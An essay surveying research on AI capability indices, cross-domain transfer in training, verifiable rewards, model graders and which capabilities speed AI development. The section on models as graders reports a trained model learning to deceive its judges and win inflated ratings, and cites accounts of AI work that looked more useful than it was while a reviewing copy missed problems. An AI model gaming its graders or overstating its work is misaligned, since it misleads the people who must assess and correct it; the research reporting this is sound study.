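A general factor would be more useful if it could compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-2 and GPT-5 have few informative benchmarks in common, because any test easy enough for GPT-2 is trivial for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this problem by using the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is

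score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is high if a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

In a hypothetical example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 27% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of −1. A middle model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. The first score gives it a capability of 1, and the second then puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 3. A new model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 3. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

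Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch has since changed the units for its published index, in which GPT-5 scores 150.

The method assumes one number is enough to describe a model, and its prediction errors show where this assumption fails. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models have scored higher in software engineering than in general. Their mathematics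 scores have been lower than their general scores, but the gap may be shrinking, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point.

These versions of the index compare models only with other models, whereas the jaggedness index compares them with people. If every model were far better than people at mathematics and far worse at office work, a model that was average for AI in both would still get similar scores in both.

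People don't fit well on the same scale as models. Most people solve nearly all simple visual puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score can't rank people above models on one test and below them on the other. An August 2026 extension of the index therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Based on the benchmarks that define them, the four abilities can be labelled abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with many steps) and performance on older question-answering tests.

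By this measure, the best models in August 2026 were above every human group in scientific knowledge. They were about as good as skilled generalists in agentic work, and probably above the average adult and below experts in abstract reasoning. The comparison on the older tests means little, because no current model has been tested on most of them. The result for science may reflect recall across many fields more than skill at research.

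The four-ability version predicted held-out scores better than a one-ability version, which is evidence that a single number can't fully describe ability. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the analysts had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is usually better than the last. Four of ten runs of the calculation still reached a different solution, which placed the human groups much lower in agentic work. The evidence that there are several abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for any date on which models passed people in one of them.

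### What one unit of progress means

A chart of the Epoch index shows roughly steady progress, while a chart of time horizons shows an explosive curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical scales. The results of Ho and colleagues support this. They found that a model's index score predicts its time horizon through the formula

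h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes. If C rises in a straight line, h rises exponentially. At 0.55 units a year the horizon doubles about every four months, so the same progress is steady on one scale and exponential on the other.

Neither scale is obviously right. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Few people would accept that this update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but it would be if capability were proportional to the time horizon, because the horizon rose by 426 minutes. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

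The index has the opposite problem, because its units depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well but space the models differently. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test designers define the scale that way. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them.

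Both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons appear to speed up in 2024, but changes in the tests could have produced both increases, so the two measures may not independently confirm that progress accelerated. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the models of the day, and after 2024 they introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks introduced since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's tasks also change in type, from very short software actions to longer jobs.

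Lewis admits that the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive, but the explanation bears on some important estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This comparison assumes that a point on the index meant the same amount of progress in both periods.

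### Do correlated scores reveal one underlying ability?

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on many seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves that ability improves the model on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and companies have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

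Two abilities can be strongly correlated just because both improve over time. Newer phones have better cameras and faster internet connections than older ones, so the two would be closely correlated across all phones sold since 2010, even though a better lens doesn't speed up downloads. Similarly, AI models from different years differ on almost every test, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

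Krakauer tested how much of the general factor is due to time by subtracting the trend from each benchmark and analysing whether each model did better or worse than expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, so time explains only part of the pattern.

The correlation that remains after accounting for release date still doesn't require a single underlying ability, because companies also differ in money and effort. Of two models released in the same week, one may come from a company with more chips, data and staff. That company can afford to train its model for mathematics, coding and science separately, and its model will probably do better at all three.

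The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests then share about 49 skills, and their scores correlate at about 49/70 = 0.7. This is close to the correlation Epoch found between different kinds of benchmark, even though improving one skill in this example never improves another. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the well-established use of *g* as a statistical summary from the unestablished claim that *g* causes performance.

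The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. METR observed in its 2025 study that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. A company with a good method of training on checkable tasks can use it to raise its scores in mathematics, coding and science. Those scores would be correlated, but they would be little evidence of how well its models do work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 evaluations, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, an ability that is hard to train with automatic checks.

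Epoch's analysis treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became exceptionally good at coding but not at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if improvement in one field readily spread to others. Neither observation rules out a mixture in which pretraining improves many abilities at once and later training improves them more selectively.

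### What the correlations can predict

A correlation can be useful for prediction even when its cause is unknown. If a new model does much better than its rivals in mathematics and science, it will probably also do better on a coding benchmark it hasn't been tested on. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Their index also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

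The relationship has also held up reasonably well over time. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5, from August 2025, a capability of 2.65. If capability grew by 0.55 units a year, the best model of September 2026 should have reached about 3.25, which their formula converts into a horizon of 27 hours. METR's latest figure for GPT-6 Astra, announced that month, is about a work week, or 40 hours. The difference equals only about two months of progress. However, this is a single case, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

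These predictions assume that companies keep training models in much the same way. In the contingent world, if a company stopped paying for training in one field, progress there would fall behind, even though scores had always risen together before. Epoch's researcher thinks broad improvement could continue in that world too, as long as growing revenue pays for work on every ability.

The same researcher suggests testing a model on an unusual task that it has not been trained on, to see whether its score matches its general capability. But outsiders don't know what companies put in their training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Controlled training experiments avoid this problem.

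## Whether training in one domain improves another

Transfer is the difference that training in one domain makes to a model's score in another. If M₀ is an untouched copy of a model, M_A is a copy trained only in domain A and S_B is a copy's score in domain B, then

transfer from A to B = S_B(M_A) − S_B(M₀)

Suppose the untouched copy scores 40% on a chemistry test and the copy trained on mathematics scores 46%, a transfer of 6 points. A third copy, given the same amount of training on chemistry, provides a comparison. If it scores 60%, then mathematics training produced 30% of the gain from direct training. When training in one domain makes a model worse at another, researchers call it negative transfer.

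Outside researchers can't make this comparison with finished commercial models, because they don't have copies that differ only in their training in one domain. They instead experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Most start with Alibaba's Qwen base models, which have had only pretraining. The ones they use have between 1.7 and 32 billion weights and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

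### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is a popular starting point because its answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not transfer to other domains. Those models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

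The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. A larger model wrote these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
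|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
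| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Spotting false information (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table, though the gain in instruction following was negligible. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores in science and planning but lowered them sharply elsewhere.

The planning test strongly affects any summary of these results, because both methods raised its score by more than 50 points. Without it, the average of the science, programming and medical scores rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with supervised fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's relative gain in other domains by its relative gain in mathematics. One of their fine-tuned models got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the model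 trained by reinforcement learning. Nearly all of that difference comes from the planning test and the fine-tuned model's small gain in mathematics.

Some of the damage may also be less serious than it looks. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's score of 2.3% suggests that it usually failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, not that it had lost the ability to recognise false information. The same problem can exaggerate positive transfer, because a base model that learns to finish with a clear answer by training on mathematics exercises may score higher on every test.

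### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Huan and colleagues' results fitted the popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. In experiments in 2026, whether the slogan held depended on the data and the length of training.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Over eight passes, however, many scores outside mathematics fell, recovered and then rose above their starting points. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

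The quality of the solutions mattered too. When Ren and colleagues used a dataset of poor solutions, the programming score dropped to 20.4%, and even the score on a standard mathematics test fell slightly. They also trained a model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%, although the game involves neither subject. This suggests that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Models trained on long solutions also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

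The usual comparison also gives reinforcement learning more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution per problem. Reinforcement learning raised the average on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8% to 43.8%, and supervised fine-tuning did worse. But supervised fine-tuning did about as well when it used the same total number of attempts, including about 98,000 with wrong answers. It did better still with a mixture of solutions, but 90% of them came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this method can't replace reinforcement learning.

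These averages also partly reflect how models present their answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, roughly what guessing would give, and one fine-tuned model scored 1.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, but mathematics practice probably did not teach the model that much about law or history.

Reinforcement learning still seems the safer choice when researchers adjust the data less carefully. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Scores on other mathematics tests improved only after the reinforcement stage.

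### Which domains help which

Finding out whether mathematics is special requires training on other domains too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a model, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science often rose after training in other domains. Scores in the other three rose little unless the model was trained on the domain being tested.

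Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any kind of training could bring out what they had learned. Giving models many attempts at each problem helps distinguish bringing out an ability from creating one. On competition mathematics, the smaller base model caught up with a version trained on all six domains once both had 64 attempts. For the most part, training had made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who owns what, the trained model solved some that the base model could not solve even with many attempts. Two other models, trained from the same base mainly on mathematics, scored about 1% on these puzzles, compared with 39% for the model trained on all six domains.

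Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how much training on mathematics helps in other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found mathematics one of the least useful of six domains to train on. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most useful of four domains. Training on it improved scores in every other domain, including a 25.9-point gain in general reasoning, while training on SQL, a database query language, lowered mathematics scores by 4.0 points. The studies used different tests and measures, so both results could be right. The effect of training in one domain on another depends on which two domains are involved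 and on what the model already knows.

The mathematics of training explains why. For each domain, the training procedure calculates a gradient, *g*, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance η in the opposite direction. A step based on domain A changes the error in domain B by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

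The dot product g_A · g_B is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the step reduces the error in both domains. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has no immediate effect on B, and if they conflict, it increases the error in B. Yang and colleagues used gradient alignment to decide which domain to train on next. Average accuracy was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than with a method that considered only how fast the model was learning in each domain.

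Training in one domain can lower performance in another, even when both are familiar. This is called negative transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on a set of fairly easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. In the visual tasks of *Gym-V* (2026), geometry training transferred least and lowered some other scores. According to the paper, training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found both gains and losses in social tasks. Training in one kind of price negotiation raised the score in a similar kind from 0.174 to 0.491, but training in scheduling meetings made the model worse at price negotiations and job interviews.

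Training can also fail to improve performance on other tasks in the same domain. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a standard form of reinforcement learning raised scores on the programming benchmarks used for training but not on other programming benchmarks. Methods that concentrated on failed attempts did raise scores on the other benchmarks.

A company that wants broad ability can train a model on many domains at once instead of relying on transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of all six domains usually matched or beat the specialists in their own domains, though the mixture contained six times as many examples as each specialist's training set. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, mixed training produced better results on every test than training on any single domain.

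### Why some abilities gain more than others

The most common explanation of uneven gains is that some tasks have verifiable rewards and others don't. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. On an ideal task, everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and many solutions can be checked at once, each in seconds. The results of these checks track quality closely and show which of two imperfect solutions is better.

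*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar view among the experts it interviewed. AI performs at expert level in some domains where answers are easy to check, including mathematics and coding, and lags elsewhere. A strategic decision, for example, may take years to play out, and even then it is hard to know how much the decision affected the outcome. Other work depends on taste or intuition, which people find hard to rate objectively.

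Verifiability can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail at tasks whose answers are easy to check. A program can easily compare a model's count of coffee mugs with the right number, yet vision caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found. Zebra puzzles are just as easy to check, but models trained on mathematics still failed at them. A verifiable reward makes it possible to train a model effectively on a task, but developers still have to do that training.

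"Hard to verify" is also a loose category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that are merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Another post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, suggests that a task may look unverifiable partly because of the limits of current models. If so, more tasks could count as easy to verify as models get better at checking.

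Training data may also explain why mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains, but Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so they could only infer its effect. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the match between a base model and a task affects conclusions about reinforcement learning. Such conclusions include the surprising claim that a single training example can work as well as a whole dataset. One example may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. The amount of data isn't the only factor, though. Ren and colleagues made a model worse at mathematics by training it on poor mathematical solutions.

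*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) treats training as a fixed budget of changes to the weights, divided among abilities. If developers devote a larger share to coding, less is left for everything else. This trade-off is weaker when abilities overlap, because changes that improve one can also improve another. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

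A small experiment shows how a training task can leave gaps of this kind. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game in which every board has five slots, each holding numbers to add up. A network was trained to predict the type of the next board, which depended only on the total in slot 1 and on earlier boards. After training, a simple readout of the network's internal state recovered the slot-1 total 97–98% of the time, but the totals in the other four slots only 5–10% of the time, even though the addition is the same in every slot.

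The network's average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences its predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. The game has two sets of odds for the next board, and they differ by that same amount, so the network was in effect using the wrong set. Supplying the correct totals removed many errors but not all. Uneven learning therefore explains only part of the network's uneven performance, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the result applies to larger systems.

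Developers tend to start with tasks they can check, so it is difficult to separate the effect of their choices from the effect of verifiability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that reinforcement learning began with simple tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and was now spreading to many others. Models may be weak in a neglected domain because it is hard to train, or only because companies haven't reached it yet.

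Finally, models may lack an ability that many tasks need. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely helped with images, which suggests that perception is a separate obstacle. AISI raises a similar possibility about memory, because people learn on the job whereas current models have no natural way to keep improving from experience after release. Some of the experts it interviewed thought that AI could not automate most intellectual work without this ability. Amodei considers the gap less serious, because a model can learn a great deal from material in its prompt. As for perception, training on the visual tasks in *Gym-V* improved performance on many others, which suggests that some visual weaknesses come from too little training.

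### Does skill spread from checkable to uncheckable work?

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If skills transfer readily between domains, companies can train models on mathematics and code and expect them to get better at strategy and writing novels too. If not, models may keep improving at work that can be checked while their other abilities fall further behind.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He said he was almost certain that AI would master both, with his remaining doubt concerning tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel objected that the emphasis on verification implied that models generalise poorly, since people get better at both kinds of task. He also asked why companies were paying for training environments that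 teach models to use particular office programs if models could learn to use them while working.

Amodei answered that the purpose is breadth, not coverage of every skill, and compared it to pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow collection of text and generalised badly, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and could do tasks it wasn't trained for. He expects breadth to have the same effect in reinforcement learning, but he gave no measurements.

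*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the dispute with a controlled experiment. Training on mathematics and training on conversation usually differ in both the tasks and the source of the reward, so Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, with rewards from either an automatic check of the answer or a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score whole responses. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers over another model's on open-ended requests.

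| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

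Training on math problems with automatically checked answers produced 45% of the gain from direct chat training on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer from problems that contain no conversation, but it seems to level off. General-Reasoner, a model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored about the same on both tests. Scores on open-ended tests did keep rising when Yin and colleagues added more chat prompts.

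Transfer from chat to math was stronger than the reverse. On MATH500, chat training produced 93% of the gain from direct training, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. On harder competition problems, it produced about 60%. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers, while formatting errors had been rare from the start, so the improvement wasn't just in presentation.

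Practice in conversation may not have taught the model mathematics. Most of the gains on checkable tasks appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that training mainly brought out what the model already knew. The experiment also provides little evidence about the work that Amodei had in mind. Most readers can recognise a helpful reply to an ordinary request, even though it is hard to check automatically, but the value of a research programme may be unclear even to experts.

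### Models as graders

If models could grade uncheckable work well enough, companies could train on it directly and would depend less on transfer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on model graders, the grader's score has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be a preference for long or confident answers. Training raises the total, which can happen through better work or through exploiting the bias.

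*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on creative writing without human ratings or help from a stronger model, using the fact that judging a piece of writing is often easier than producing it. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, by 14.6%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how such training can go wrong. They treated one strong model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When they trained another model on scores from judges that answered immediately, those scores kept rising while the strong model's ratings began to fall. A model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring received very high ratings from the strong model, but it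 had learned to deceive the judges rather than give better answers. The deception also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where this small model beat a much stronger one in creative writing about 90% of the time.

This is a reason for caution about Yin and colleagues' open-ended scores, which also come from model judges. Their result held after a correction for length and formatting, but only human readers could rule out subtler biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. Human ratings have limits too, because the preferences of non-experts can't show that writing is of expert quality, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out.

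Users encounter a similar problem outside training. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes hard-to-check projects that seemed to go well until people discovered that the AI had been much less useful than they thought. A second copy of the AI helped review the work but systematically missed some problems.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

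AISI suggests that progress on hard-to-verify tasks might show up as wins in competitions without automatic grading, such as essay prizes. But a model that wins an essay prize may have learned to write good essays from training on essays, rather than from training on tasks that are easy to verify.

A better test would train several copies of a strong model only on checkable work, giving each copy a different amount. Experts would then grade the copies' research proposals, strategies or stories without knowing which copy wrote each one. If the grades kept rising with the amount of checkable training, and the gains were a good fraction of those from direct training, the results would strongly support Amodei's view. If the grades levelled off while mathematics and coding continued to improve, as Yin and colleagues' results weakly suggest, Patel's doubts would look justified. The test would have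 to use work that demands expertise, since answers can become more polite and complete for much simpler reasons.

The same experts could also grade copies trained with model judges. If the experts' grades rose along with the judges' scores, companies could improve models at uncheckable work by training them on it directly, even if training on mathematics and code helped little.

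## Which capabilities help build better AI

Some of a model's capabilities help its developer build the next model, while others are useful only to customers. A capability feeds back into AI development if improving it, with everything else fixed, makes the next AI system arrive sooner or need less compute to run. A company that halves the compute its research agents need can run twice as many on the same chips, or use the spare chips for experiments.

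The test keeps everything else fixed, so it excludes any benefit a capability has through improving other capabilities. Suppose practice in geometry also makes a model better at programming, and the better programming speeds up work on its successor. Only programming counts as feeding back. The test also measures the value of a further gain in a capability, not its total value. A research agent that couldn't read English would be useless, but current agents read so well that a further gain would save very little time.

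A capability can help build better AI without being general. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on the automation of AI research, gives the example of Theano, an early software library for deep learning. Researchers used to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting the weights of each new kind of model, which was slow and error-prone. Theano automated this work and could do little else, yet it and its successors sped up the whole field. The essay argues that AI improves AI mainly through many specialised tools like this, each of which makes some part of the work easier, rather than through one system that rewrites itself.

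### Four routes from a capability to a better system

Better software is the fastest route to better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can use improved AI systems for further research almost immediately. An engineer who writes faster training code can use it as soon as it passes its tests.

Training data takes longer to have an effect, because a model has to train on it first. The largest training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also improve a finished model with shorter rounds of extra training. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with a way to score attempts), far more than he could have made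 himself. Model-made data may soon matter more, since Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

Better chips take years to arrive, because someone has to manufacture them and build data centres to hold them.

The last route is revenue from customers, which the company spends on compute. It can rent existing chips quickly if any are available, but adding to the world's supply takes years. Almost any ability that people will pay for, including translation and tax advice, helps build better AI in this way, so it is more informative to ask how much a capability helps, and how soon, than whether it helps at all.

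Speed matters because early gains help produce later ones. Suppose a company makes its training software 1% more efficient every month, while a chip designer finds a 14% improvement that takes two years to reach data centres. By then, the software gains have compounded to about 27% (1.01^24 ≈ 1.27), and the company has been using the first of them for almost two years.

### Six phases of AI research

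A list of what AI researchers do helps show which skills feed back through software and data. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its closest entry for AI researchers includes vague tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of more than 60 tasks in six phases. The table gives the phases as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises them. The skills in the last column are inferences from the work and are not part of Epoch's list.

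| Phase | Work | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where resources go | Research taste, forecasting |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Forming hypotheses, planning experiments, software architecture |
| Build | Code and datasets | Programming, judging the quality of data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Monitoring, debugging, knowledge of large computer systems |
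| Analyse | Experiments, models, use after release, outside research | Statistics, careful reading, spotting errors |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Clear and accurate writing |

Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's judgements. The task list describes how people work now, and AI systems doing research might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, if they can share information in other ways.

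OpenAI used the six phases to classify the text that its coding agents produced for researchers. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal share, which suggests that agents were doing far more building and running than deciding. That share probably understates how much planning matters, though, because a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence while its code may take thousands of lines.

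### Coding

AI that can program helps build better AI through the software it writes, but how much it helps depends on what the software is for. Code that runs during training can help the next model directly, whereas code for a shopping website helps only by earning money.

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented early example (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that chips run repeatedly, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by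 1%.

The second result completed a turn of the feedback loop, because Gemini had helped to train Gemini faster. It was also a small turn. If a kernel takes up a share *s* of training time and becomes *k* times as fast, training time falls by

s(1 − 1/k)

With k = 1.23 and a fall of 1%, s is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to find further savings elsewhere. The scheduling rule helped with everything Google runs, but a company can recover the same wasted capacity only once. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each round of the loop took months.

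Later models are much better at this kind of work, as the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test shows. But that test uses a program for training a small model, and the program has plenty of room for improvement. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for the largest training runs, so the same skill would speed it up less. Coding ability is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

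### Debugging and monitoring

Debugging can matter more than writing code, because one fault can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little written context and access to the cluster. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

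Suppose a training run needs 90 days of computing but loses another 10 to crashes and undetected faults. An agent that halves the lost time makes the model available five days sooner, without any new training ideas. Such an agent could save at most 10 days, but it would save chip time as well as staff time. Current models are still unreliable on the hardest faults. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

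### Chip design and robotics

In 2025, AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip. By November 2026, OpenAI had used its models to optimise circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running finished models, and was doing the same kind of work with the chip company AMD. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% gain in power, performance and area, which chip designers trade off against one another. AI also cut about a year of development to less than five months. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, reports that OpenAI developed Jalapeño in half the usual time.

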